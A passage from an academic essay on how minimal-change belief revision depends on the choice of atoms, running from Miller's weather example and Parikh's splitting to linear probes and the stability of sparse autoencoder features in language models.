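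Methods other than maximum entropy have this problem too. Suppose a method assigns "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, and gives the same answers after any translation. We could translate "colourful" as "red", "blue" or "green", so each of these must have probability $\alpha$. But we could also translate it as the single phrase "red, blue or green", which must then have probability $\alpha$ too. If an object can have only one of these colours, the probability of that phrase must also be $3\alpha$, which is impossible because $\alpha$ is greater than 0.

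Halpern and Koller consider translations that are more general than permutations, since a translation can split one proposition into several. They prove that a method whose conclusions stay the same under every such translation can conclude almost nothing from purely factual premises beyond what follows by logic. If the premises neither imply a proposition nor rule it out, the method can conclude only that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1.

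They take this as support for the view that the choice of language carries real information about the world. That seems right only up to a point, and they give an example of the difficulty. An agent with temperature and motion sensors may well describe the world differently from one with colour and distance sensors. But suppose that neither has observed anything yet, and that both can talk about the distance to a tree. It would be odd if the agents had different opinions about that distance, and odder still if they changed their minds after swapping sensors.

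### Surviving only some translations

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller propose requiring the same answers only under reasonable translations. One might accept a change from "colourful" to "red, blue or green" but not from "red" to "sparrow". Someone then has to decide which translations are reasonable, but this demands less than choosing a single correct vocabulary.

Marquis and Schwind's *Lost in Translation* (2011) takes the same approach to belief revision. They define language independence as robustness under the translation of symbols, distinguish it from independence of syntax, and study several restricted families of translations. They find that rational revision operators, those that satisfy the standard postulates, can lack even the most basic nontrivial form of language independence. Operators based on the Hamming distance (the number of flips) have this form, and those based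 on the drastic distance are even more robust. In the longer journal version, Marquis and Schwind (2014) extend the study to belief update, where some rational operators also lack the most basic form.

It is easy to construct a rule that satisfies the postulates but fails this test. One such rule counts flips and breaks ties by leaving unchanged the atom that comes first in the alphabet. Suppose an agent believes $a$ and $b$, then learns that at least one of them is false. It keeps $a$. If we swap the names of the two atoms, the beliefs and the new information are written exactly as before, so the agent again keeps $a$, which now stands for the other proposition. The postulates don't exclude this rule, because they allow any ranking of the worlds outside the belief set.

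We can compare this rule with the other two on the same example. Three worlds are compatible with the news.

| Rule | Translations it survives, out of 24 | Worlds left open after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, with ties broken alphabetically | 4 | 1 |
| Dalal's rule | 8 | 2 |
| Drastic distance | 24 | 3 |

The alphabetical rule is unaffected only by translations that replace atoms with their negations. It gives the most definite result, but for a reason nobody would defend. Dalal's rule is also unaffected by swapping the atoms' names, so it can't break the tie between $a$ and $b$. The drastic distance can't even exclude the world where both are false.

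### Adding atoms

So far we have replaced one set of atoms with another of the same size. We could also add atoms. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams show in *Modelling Belief-Revision Functions at Extended Languages* (2020) that how many different revision rules Dalal's method can then produce depends on whether we also restrict the worlds.

Adding atoms does not by itself change how Dalal's rule ranks the old worlds. Suppose we add an atom $c$ that can be true or false in any old world. To find the distance to an old world, Dalal's rule uses the nearest new world that agrees with it on the old atoms. That new world can copy the truth value of $c$ from a world the agent considers possible, so $c$ adds no flips. Aravanis and colleagues prove that no number of extra atoms can turn Dalal's rule into a different AGM rule.

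The situation changes if we allow only one combination of the new atoms with each old world. Their example has two atoms, $a$ and $b$, and an agent that believes both. Counting flips puts the world where only $a$ is false level with the world where only $b$ is false. Suppose that we want the agent to give up $b$ more readily than $a$. We add an atom $c$, which the agent also believes, and admit just four of the eight resulting worlds:

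| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Flips from the world where all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1 |
| false | true | false | 2 |
| false | false | false | 3 |

The tie is gone. In the admitted worlds, $c$ always has the same truth value as $a$, so giving up $a$ now takes two flips instead of one.

Aravanis and colleagues also produce a ranking in which the last three worlds tie, by admitting only the worlds where $c$ is true exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same truth value. This is the $c$ from the Louvre example. If we treat $t$, $l$ and $c$ all as atoms, without favouring any two of them, every pair of different worlds is exactly two flips apart, so Dalal's rule becomes full-meet revision.

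With enough extra atoms and suitable restrictions, Dalal's method can reproduce every AGM rule. Aravanis and colleagues show that $2^n-3+n$ extra atoms are enough for $n$ original ones. This bound is 3 for two original atoms, 8 for three and 1,031 for ten, although the two-atom example needed only one extra atom. The bound grows quickly because a ranking without ties has $2^n$ levels, and a count of flips can take that many values only with at least $2^n-1$ atoms.

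They describe the result as a conceptual reduction of all AGM rules to Dalal's, and hope that it will let software written for Dalal's rule handle the others. That hope may be reasonable for small problems, but the conceptual claim is weaker than it sounds, because they choose the restriction separately for each belief set. The atom $c$ can be a copy of $a$ while the agent believes $a$ and $b$, and mean something else once its beliefs change. Choosing these restrictions therefore requires much the same information as writing down a ranking for every belief set, which Dalal's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

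A single restriction for all belief sets would not be enough. Suppose an agent is certain which of three worlds, $A$, $B$ and $C$, is actual, but then learns that it is one of the other two. The AGM postulates allow the agent to move from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$, and from $C$ to $A$. If these choices came from counting flips in one fixed vocabulary, $B$ would have to be closer to $A$ than $C$ is, $C$ closer to $B$ than $A$ is, and $A$ closer to $C$ than $B$ is. Since the number of flips between two worlds is the same in both directions, these conditions would make the distance between $A$ and $B$ smaller than itself.

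## Arguments for treating some propositions as basic

The dependence of Dalal's and Satoh's rules on the list of atoms would matter much less if there were more reason to treat some propositions as atoms than others. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about whether there is, as part of a debate about how close a false theory can be to the truth.

### Miller's weather example

Karl Popper argued that science can make progress even if all its theories turn out to be false, because later theories can be closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes his first definition of this closeness. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones.

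In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. These three atoms give 256 propositions, and any complete but false description of the weather implies exactly 64 true ones and 64 false ones, whether it gets one detail wrong or all three. The definition fails for much the same reason that counting every proposition makes all changes the same size.

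Tichý proposed counting only the atoms that a theory gets wrong. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "not hot, rainy, windy" has one error and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" has three, as one would expect.

Miller replied by defining two new kinds of weather. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and we can describe every theory in the new terms.

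| Weather | Errors with atoms hot, rainy, windy | Errors with atoms hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | 1 |

Cold, rainy and windy weather is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, so the theory that had one error now has three. The theory that had three errors now has only one, because cold, dry and still weather is both Minnesotan and Arizonan. If an agent believes it is hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that one of these two theories is right, Dalal's rule selects the first theory with the old atoms and the second with the new ones.

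As in the Louvre example, we can define each set of atoms in terms of the other, so we can't dismiss the new atoms as more complicated. The problem extends beyond all-or-nothing theories. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) applies a variant of Miller's argument to the accuracy of degrees of belief.

### Natural properties

The obvious reply is that heat, rain and wind are real features of the weather, while Miller invented the other two properties. David Lewis held that some properties are natural in this sense and have a special place in the laws of physics. David Armstrong thought that developed science should tell us which properties are real, so the basic terms of our best physics would be our best guess at what those properties are.

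The best-known argument for treating some propositions as basic uses Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after that date will be blue. Nobody expects this, and one explanation is that green is a natural property and grue is not.

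This may be right about green, but a list taken from fundamental physics would contain properties like mass, and it's hard to see how we could use it to decide whether "the Louvre is in Paris" should be an atom. Lewis allowed naturalness to come in degrees, which helps a little, but someone would still have to work out the degrees.

Evidence also raises a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the weather example. Suppose we know only that it is rainy, and we compare "not hot, rainy, windy" with "not hot, not rainy, windy". With the original atoms, the first theory has one fewer error, whatever the rest of the weather is like. With Miller's atoms, the theories differ only on whether the weather is Minnesotan, and we can't tell which is right without knowing whether it is hot. So knowing that it is rainy gives us no reason to prefer either theory until we know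 which atoms are natural. One could answer that we may also learn from evidence which properties are natural, for example by finding out which ones have causes and effects.

### Titelbaum's argument about evidence

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that evidence alone is not enough for this, and that this is a problem for any account of how we should draw conclusions from evidence. Suppose a number from 1 to 10 is drawn at random, and we learn only that it is between 1 and 5. This favours "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", though it neither proves nor rules out either one. Many philosophers think that such favouring is objective, meaning that it depends only on the evidence and the two hypotheses, not on who is considering them.

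Suppose the relation of evidence favouring one hypothesis over another treated all properties alike. Evidence could not then favour either of two hypotheses if exchanging some predicates turned each into the other and left the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum shows that for any evidence and two hypotheses that are logically independent, we can build an equally expressive language in which such an exchange exists. The evidence therefore never favours either hypothesis in these cases. It excludes some possible worlds but doesn't rank the rest. This reasoning is close to the permutation proof for belief revision.

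An objective relation must therefore prefer some properties before any evidence comes in. Titelbaum imagines Pedro, who accepts this and tries to discover the natural properties from his evidence. The evidence doesn't logically imply any list of them, so Pedro has to decide which list it favours, and he already needs the list to do that. Using informal judgement instead of a formal theory doesn't help, and neither does working out the list and the favoured hypotheses together, because the same result applies to any procedure that takes in evidence and two hypotheses and gives a verdict.

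Titelbaum argues that Pedro can't simply trust the words people already use, even though Lewis's theory of language says that words tend to refer to natural properties. Titelbaum's example is a chemist in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier introduced "oxygen" in a theory meant to replace the phlogiston theory. "Phlogiston" was the older word, but this was no reason to think that it referred to anything natural. The chemist needed to know which theory the evidence supported, and so faced the same problem as Pedro.

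One can still hold that we know the natural properties without evidence, by reason or intuition. Titelbaum admits having no proof that this is impossible, but points out that our sense of which properties are contrived is unreliable. "Bilaterally symmetrical" has a complex definition in terms of having a fin on the left and having a fin on the right, but biologists readily use it. "At home" referred to three different places while Titelbaum was a graduate student, yet one could safely predict that Titelbaum would be at home at the end of each day.

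Titelbaum suggests giving up the idea that favouring is objective in this sense and accepting that it usually depends on something about the person who weighs the evidence. "Hot" may still be a better atom than "Minnesotan", but the argument shows that if it is, we can't have learned this from evidence alone.

### The inquirer's own concepts

If favouring depends on the person, we could let each inquirer's own concepts supply the atoms. Tichý took a strong version of this position in 1976 and 1978, denying that Miller's two languages are translations of each other. Raclavský explains in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that, for Tichý, a possible world is an assignment of true or false to the inquirer's basic conditions. Worlds made from hot, rainy and windy are therefore different from worlds made from hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and no sentence about the first kind means the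 same as a sentence about the second. The two error counts then belong to two different theories, so no theory's count changes. If Miller instead meant "Minnesotan" as an abbreviation within the original language, Tichý would replace it with its definition before counting.

It is hard to believe that the two languages describe different possibilities. Raclavský accepts that the same air moves and the same drops of water fall under either description. If changing the atoms changed the possibilities described, an agent with the atoms "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" ($t$) and "the Louvre is in Paris" ($l$) would share no beliefs about the Louvre with an agent whose atoms are $t$ and "either both are in Paris or neither is" ($c$), although both could go to the same street and look at the same building. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and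 momentum, and they don't usually think that this choice changes what the theory describes.

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto holds that closeness to the truth is relative to a system of concepts. Raclavský agrees, and compares Miller's demand to insisting that a distance have the same number in metres and in yards. But Miller's example is troubling because changing the weather atoms reverses which of two theories is nearer the truth. Converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is nearer, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor.

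The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, as a result, two groups of meteorologists could have the same evidence and make seemingly equivalent conjectures, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Anyone who wants to say that science makes progress will then want to say that some systems of concepts are better than others, which leads back to natural properties.

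The dependence of minimal change on representation is less of a problem in belief revision, where someone can specify which propositions to count. But if two people count different propositions, each can correctly say that their own change was the smaller one.

Another approach is to look for the atoms in the way people organise their concepts. Graham Oddie, who developed Tichý's approach, treats possibilities as points in a space. A region of this space is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. Gärdenfors later proposed that genuine properties are convex regions in a space of qualities, and supported this with linguistic and other empirical data. This may well be a good theory of human concepts, but it presupposes the dimensions of the space. If we use $t$ and $l$ as the dimensions, the worlds where $c$ is true are opposite corners of a square, so $c$ isn't convex.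 If we use $t$ and $c$ instead, the worlds where $l$ is true are opposite corners, so $l$ isn't convex.

### Vocabulary as a source of information

One could also build on Delgrande and Schaub's defence of their rule by arguing that people choose their atoms for good reasons and that a rule should use the information in that choice.

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, gives an everyday example in which the atom that looks contrived is the right one. Two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to the cinema together, so very likely either both are home or neither is. Their parent's atoms are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", and the parent believes that the children are still out. When the parent finds Uma at home, they still believe the second atom and conclude that Vikram is home too. If the atoms were "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home",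 the parent would continue to believe under Dalal's rule that Vikram was out.

This has the same logical form as the Louvre example with atoms $t$ and $c$, where the conclusion seemed absurd. But children who go out together usually come home together, whereas nobody expects the Louvre to move with the Eiffel Tower. The parent has expressed this knowledge by choosing a particular atom.

However, a list of atoms is a poor way to store such knowledge. Suppose the parent finds Vikram at home instead. "Vikram is home" isn't one of the atoms, and two worlds are consistent with it. If both children are home, only the atom about Uma has flipped. If Vikram is home alone, only the atom about both or neither has flipped. Dalal's rule ranks these worlds equally, so the parent can't tell whether Uma is home, although the reason for expecting the children to be together is the same whichever child the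 parent finds.

Using "Vikram is home" as an atom instead of "Uma is home" reverses the problem. None of the three two-atom vocabularies gives the sensible answer for both children. A plausibility ranking does, by placing the world where both are home above the worlds where only one is. Ranking the atoms by importance, as Peppas and colleagues do, could also break the tie, but this too adds information that the list of atoms didn't contain.

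### Splitting beliefs by subject

Parikh's main proposal is to use the vocabulary to decide which beliefs new information can affect. If someone's belief about where their children are turns out to be false, their beliefs about an election in India should stay as they are.

Two lists that divide the atoms between them split a belief set if we can write the whole set as one sentence that uses only atoms from the first list and another that uses only atoms from the second. For example, the beliefs "$p$, and either $q$ or $r$" split into a part about $p$ and a part about $q$ and $r$, but the second part doesn't split any further. Parikh proves that every belief set over a finite list of atoms has a unique finest splitting, and Kourousias and Makinson (2007) extend the proof to infinite lists in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*.

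Parikh then adds a new postulate, called axiom P. Suppose $K$ consists of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and their consequences, where $\alpha$ uses only atoms from the first list and $\beta$ only atoms from the second. If the new sentence $\varphi$ also uses only atoms from the first list, then

$$K*\varphi=(\alpha\circ\varphi)+\beta.$$

Here $\alpha\circ\varphi$ is the revision of $\alpha$ by $\varphi$ within the first list, and the plus sign means adding $\beta$ and whatever then follows. The agent revises the part of its beliefs that the news is about and keeps the rest. In Parikh's example, someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and changes their mind about her. They should still think that Barbara is rich, unless they also believe something that connects the two women.

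Axiom P excludes full-meet revision, which would discard the belief about Barbara. Dalal's and Satoh's rules both satisfy the axiom, because flipping atoms that the new information doesn't involve only makes a change larger. Parikh left out the last two AGM postulates because he saw no strong intuitive reason to accept them. However, Delgrande and Peppas, in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, cite a later proof that the axiom is consistent with all eight postulates.

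The splitting itself depends on the atoms. In the earlier example, an agent believes that both buildings are in Paris and learns that the Tower is not.

| Atoms | Atoms that the news involves | What axiom P requires |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ and $l$ | $t$ | Keep $l$, so the Louvre is in Paris |
| $t$ and $c$ | $t$ | Keep $c$, so the Louvre is not in Paris |
| $l$ and $c$ | both | Nothing about the Louvre |

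Parikh notes that the results still hold if one chooses other atoms, which is true for each vocabulary on its own. But no consistent rule can satisfy the axiom in the first two vocabularies at once, since $l$, $c$ and "not $t$" contradict each other. Relevance therefore still depends on vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which beliefs count as separate subjects.

The same happens with an agent whose only belief is "$t$ if and only if $l$". With atoms $t$ and $l$, this belief doesn't split, because it needs both atoms. With atoms $t$ and $c$, the belief is $c$, and Parikh would say that the agent's beliefs are confined to that atom. Now suppose the agent learns that exactly one of the buildings is in Paris. With atoms $t$ and $c$, the agent cannot form an opinion about which one under axiom P, because the news is only about $c$ and the agent had no opinion about $t$. With atoms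 $t$ and $l$, the axiom has no effect, and the agent may conclude that the Tower is the one in Paris.

Makinson (2009), in *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing*, proves this kind of dependence for relevance in general. If an agent believes $t$ and $l$ and these are the atoms, $t$ is irrelevant to whether the Louvre is in Paris. If the atoms are instead $t$ and $c$, "the Louvre is in Paris" becomes "$t$ if and only if $c$", which contains $t$, so $t$ becomes relevant. Relevance can therefore change when the atoms are replaced, but not when the beliefs are rewritten as equivalent sentences. Makinson expects the same dependence in any concept that gives atoms a special role, and leaves open whether we should abandon such concepts or accept that they have legitimate uses.

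Even with the atoms fixed, a belief set may not contain enough information to determine what is relevant to what. Delgrande and Peppas describe an agent who believes that Alice and Bob were both at a party. Alice and Bob may be a couple who are always together, or they may never have met. The belief set is the same either way, since "Alice was there if and only if Bob was" already follows from the two beliefs. If the agent learns that Alice was not there, axiom P requires it to keep the belief that Bob was there, which is sensible if they are strangers but not if they are a couple.

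Delgrande and Peppas's second example is less convincing. An agent believes that Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone, and then learns that she has a different car. Delgrande and Peppas think that this shouldn't affect the agent's beliefs about her phone. Axiom P doesn't ensure this, because the original belief can't be split into one about her car and one about her phone. But if the news means that she has no Honda, it is consistent with the original belief, and the two together imply that she has an iPhone. The AGM postulates then require the agent to believe that she has one.

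Both works respond by letting the user say what is relevant. Makinson lets the user list pairs of atoms that any splitting must keep together. Delgrande and Peppas let the user declare that, in given circumstances, one set of atoms is independent of the rest. People can often judge relevance more easily than they can say which propositions are basic. For example, almost anyone could say whether moving the Tower would move the Louvre. But in both systems the user states relevance in terms of atoms, and so must also choose the atoms.

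Probabilities can sometimes help with that choice. Suppose each building has a 90 percent probability of being in Paris, and learning where one is doesn't change the probability for the other. Then $c$ has a probability of 82 percent, but this falls to 10 percent if the Tower is elsewhere. So $t$ is independent of $l$ but not of $c$, which is a reason to treat $t$ and $l$ as the separate subjects. The test fails if the Louvre's probability is exactly one half, because $t$ is then independent of both. The probabilities are also an extra input, and if Titelbaum is right, nobody can work them out from evidence alone.

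## Candidates for basic propositions inside a network

In logic, the user chooses which propositions to treat as atoms. In a language model, the network's structure may settle the choice, because training has organised its internal parts to do particular jobs. If some of those parts stood for particular propositions, we could take those propositions as atoms and count how many an edit changes.

### Networks with an atom for each input

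For one kind of network, the atoms are easy to find. Aravanis considers networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and which use a threshold to make the output 0 or 1. Each input has its own atom, so a world assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and the network's belief set allows exactly the worlds for which the output is 1. One of these networks learns to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Early in training, it outputs 1 for all eight worlds, so it has no beliefs beyond logical truths. By the end, its belief set consists of "$a$ and $b$, or $a$ and $c$, or $b$ and $c$" and everything that follows from it. Another network tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 100 black or white pixels, so it has 100 atoms.

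Aravanis makes limited use of Dalal's rule, to break a large change of belief into steps. An agent that rejects four atoms and ends up accepting all four can pass through worlds that differ from its starting point in one atom, then two, then three. The account of training uses other revision rules and assumes that the output for any given input changes at most once during training. It starts from a ranking in which all the excluded worlds tie, as in full-meet revision, and Aravanis chooses the sentences for each revision by looking at the outputs before and after each update. The same proof would therefore work with any choice of atoms.

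We could also write a language model's prompts in bits. With 50,000 possible tokens, each token takes 16 bits, so a ten-token prompt would give 160 atoms. But these atoms would describe the prompt, as in "the third token has an odd number", rather than state facts such as "the Louvre is in Paris". Two tokens whose numbers differ in one bit would count as close together, although the numbering is unrelated to their meaning. A fact that a model has learned about Paris shows in how it completes many different prompts, so we have to look for the atoms inside the network or in its answers.

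### The freedom to change coordinates

Current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at a given point is an activation. Each layer also contains hidden units, or neurons, which apply a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

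Neurons were the first candidates for basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers gave up on them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers now look instead at directions in activation space, each a particular mixture of the activation vector's coordinates.

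Directions raise the problem of vocabulary again. Let $h$ be the activation at some layer and let $g$ be everything the network does with it afterwards, so that the output is $g(h)$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace the activation with $h' = Ah$ and the rest of the network with $g'(h') = g(A^{-1}h')$. Then

$$g'(h') = g(A^{-1}Ah) = g(h),$$

and every prompt gets the same output as before. The outputs therefore don't favour any one set of coordinates, a point that Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses to argue for measuring changes in outputs.

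Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and we replace them with $u$ and $u+v$. Here are two possible changes to the activation:

| Change in $u$ and $v$ | Length | The same change in $u$ and $u+v$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $(1, 1)$ | 1.41 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 1.41 | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |

The first change is smaller in the old coordinates and the second is smaller in the new ones, whether we measure length or count the coordinates that change. The Louvre example had the same structure, with truth values in place of numbers.

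The derivation lets $g'$ be any function at all. A real transformer can absorb only some of these changes by adjusting its weights. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. We can fold the learned weights into the next matrix. The division that remains treats all directions alike, so for any rotation $Q$, normalising and then rotating gives the same vector as rotating and then normalising:

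$$\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert} = Q\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

We can rotate the whole residual stream without changing any output by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by $Q$ and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The rotation must be the same at every layer, because each layer adds to what the earlier ones wrote. Some models, including GPT-2, also subtract the average of the coordinates before dividing, but this step is linear, so we can move it into the weights as well. If we instead used a matrix that stretches some directions more than others, the weights could not in general compensate, because the change in a vector's size would depend on its direction.

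Other parts of the network allow different changes that leave its output the same. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass their values from one matrix to another with only averaging in between, so we can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. Neurons allow much less freedom. We can reorder them, and if their nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out both the reordering and the rescaling. The rescaling does not work for smoother functions such as the one in GPT-2.

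We can't mix neurons, however, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but adding the inputs first gives 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Researchers therefore say that neurons form a privileged basis.

We could therefore define a version of Dalal's distance that counts the neurons whose values change, since reordering and rescaling neurons would not affect the count. But the count would still depend on more than the network's behaviour. Replacing one neuron with two copies, each with half the output weights, would leave every output the same, and a change in that neuron would then count twice. A neuron's value is also a number, so someone would have to choose a threshold above which it counts as true. They would also have to say what proposition the neuron represents, which is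 hard if it responds to several unrelated things.

### What a linear probe can read

One advantage of directions over coordinates is the evidence that networks use them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello. They then trained probes, small separate models that take an activation as input, to tell whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activation to represent a black tile as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The contents of the squares therefore look rather like atoms that the network itself uses.

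Suppose that a network stored the facts about Paris in this way, with $t$ (the Tower is in Paris) along one direction and $l$ (the Louvre is in Paris) along another. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, could then read $t$ and $l$ but not $c$ (either both are in Paris or neither is). The four worlds would lie at the corners of a parallelogram, with $c$ true at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two. Any invertible linear change of coordinates turns a parallelogram into another parallelogram, so it would preserve this difference between $l$ and $c$. We found no such difference using Dalal's and Satoh's rules.

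This depends on the network having no separate direction for $c$. If it has one, a linear probe can read all three propositions and so doesn't distinguish between them. A linear probe can also fit labels by luck. In $d$ dimensions, it can divide $d+1$ points in any way unless they all lie in one hyperplane. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so a probe could fit almost any labels for 769 of them. Testing the probe on new examples and altering the activations, as Li and colleagues did, makes a lucky fit much less likely. But the researchers chose to ask whether tiles were black or white. They could have described the same boards by asking whether each tile belongs to the player about to move.

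### How sparse autoencoders find features

Probes can find only what someone thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features that nobody has to specify in advance, so many researchers hoped they would reveal the units a network itself uses.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts at a time. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

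$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many millions of activations, to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the error of the approximation, and $S$ is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the nonzero entries in $f(x)$. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and instead sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. Researchers look at the texts for which a feature's entry is large to find out what the feature stands for.

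Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. One feature responds mainly to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. Features also don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and turn the feature directions with it, the error and the penalty stay the same. Stretching the stream unevenly would change the error and might lead to different features, but we have seen that a transformer's weights generally can't compensate for such a stretch.

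### Whether there is one right list of features

Features would be better suited to serve as basic propositions if there were only one possible list of them. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether autoencoder features meet this standard using eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

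They first moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its approximation, so it had been missing something useful. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had nothing like it. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature autoencoder, to see whether those directions had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. This is good evidence that many features are composite, but the decomposition accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so much of each feature may not be made of such parts.

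Leask and colleagues explain the composites with an imaginary network that represents coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. With six features, turning a blue square into a red square changes two of them, and turning it into a red circle changes four. With nine, both changes switch one feature off and another on, so any two different objects are equally far apart, as they are under the drastic distance.

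Paulo and Belrose kept the autoencoder's size fixed and varied only its random starting weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its partner had nearly the same direction in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42 percent were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia from different starting weights, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

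A larger experiment gives more support to the case for privileged features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Removing some of the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

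When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Autoencoders trained on the random network could still produce features with convincing automatic explanations, so a plausible label proves little. But the difference in stability is hard to explain unless training gives a network some preferred directions.

Together, the unstable features span much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Different runs recovered the same plane with different axes, so the choice of coordinates is again arbitrary in those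 parts of the network where the data don't determine it.

The share of stable features also depends on the researcher's choices. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 percent. An older type of autoencoder reached 81 percent but approximated the activations less well. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even sharper drop in the small model Pythia-70m. About 64 percent of features recurred across three starting points when 64 could be active at once, but only about 3 percent did when 256 could. Most features in the 256 setting were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent were stable.

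Better methods may well raise these numbers. Lim and colleagues have a classifier that predicts from a single run which features will recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between runs to the independence of the encoder and decoder, and reports that aligning the two during training makes runs agree more. It also warns that another method seemed stable only because all its runs shared the same starting weights. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary for a canonical list of features but not sufficient. Even if all starting weights led to the same features, we would still have to choose the size of the list, which determines whether "blue square" is one feature or two.

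### From features to beliefs

Most features stand for concepts, and a concept is neither true nor false. An active Golden Gate Bridge feature does not tell us what, if anything, the network represents about the bridge. In a more worrying example from Chalmers, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, and the network could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To identify propositions, we would also need to know how the network binds concepts together. Chalmers describes some progress on this by Feng and colleagues, who used separate probes for names, countries and the link between them to recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

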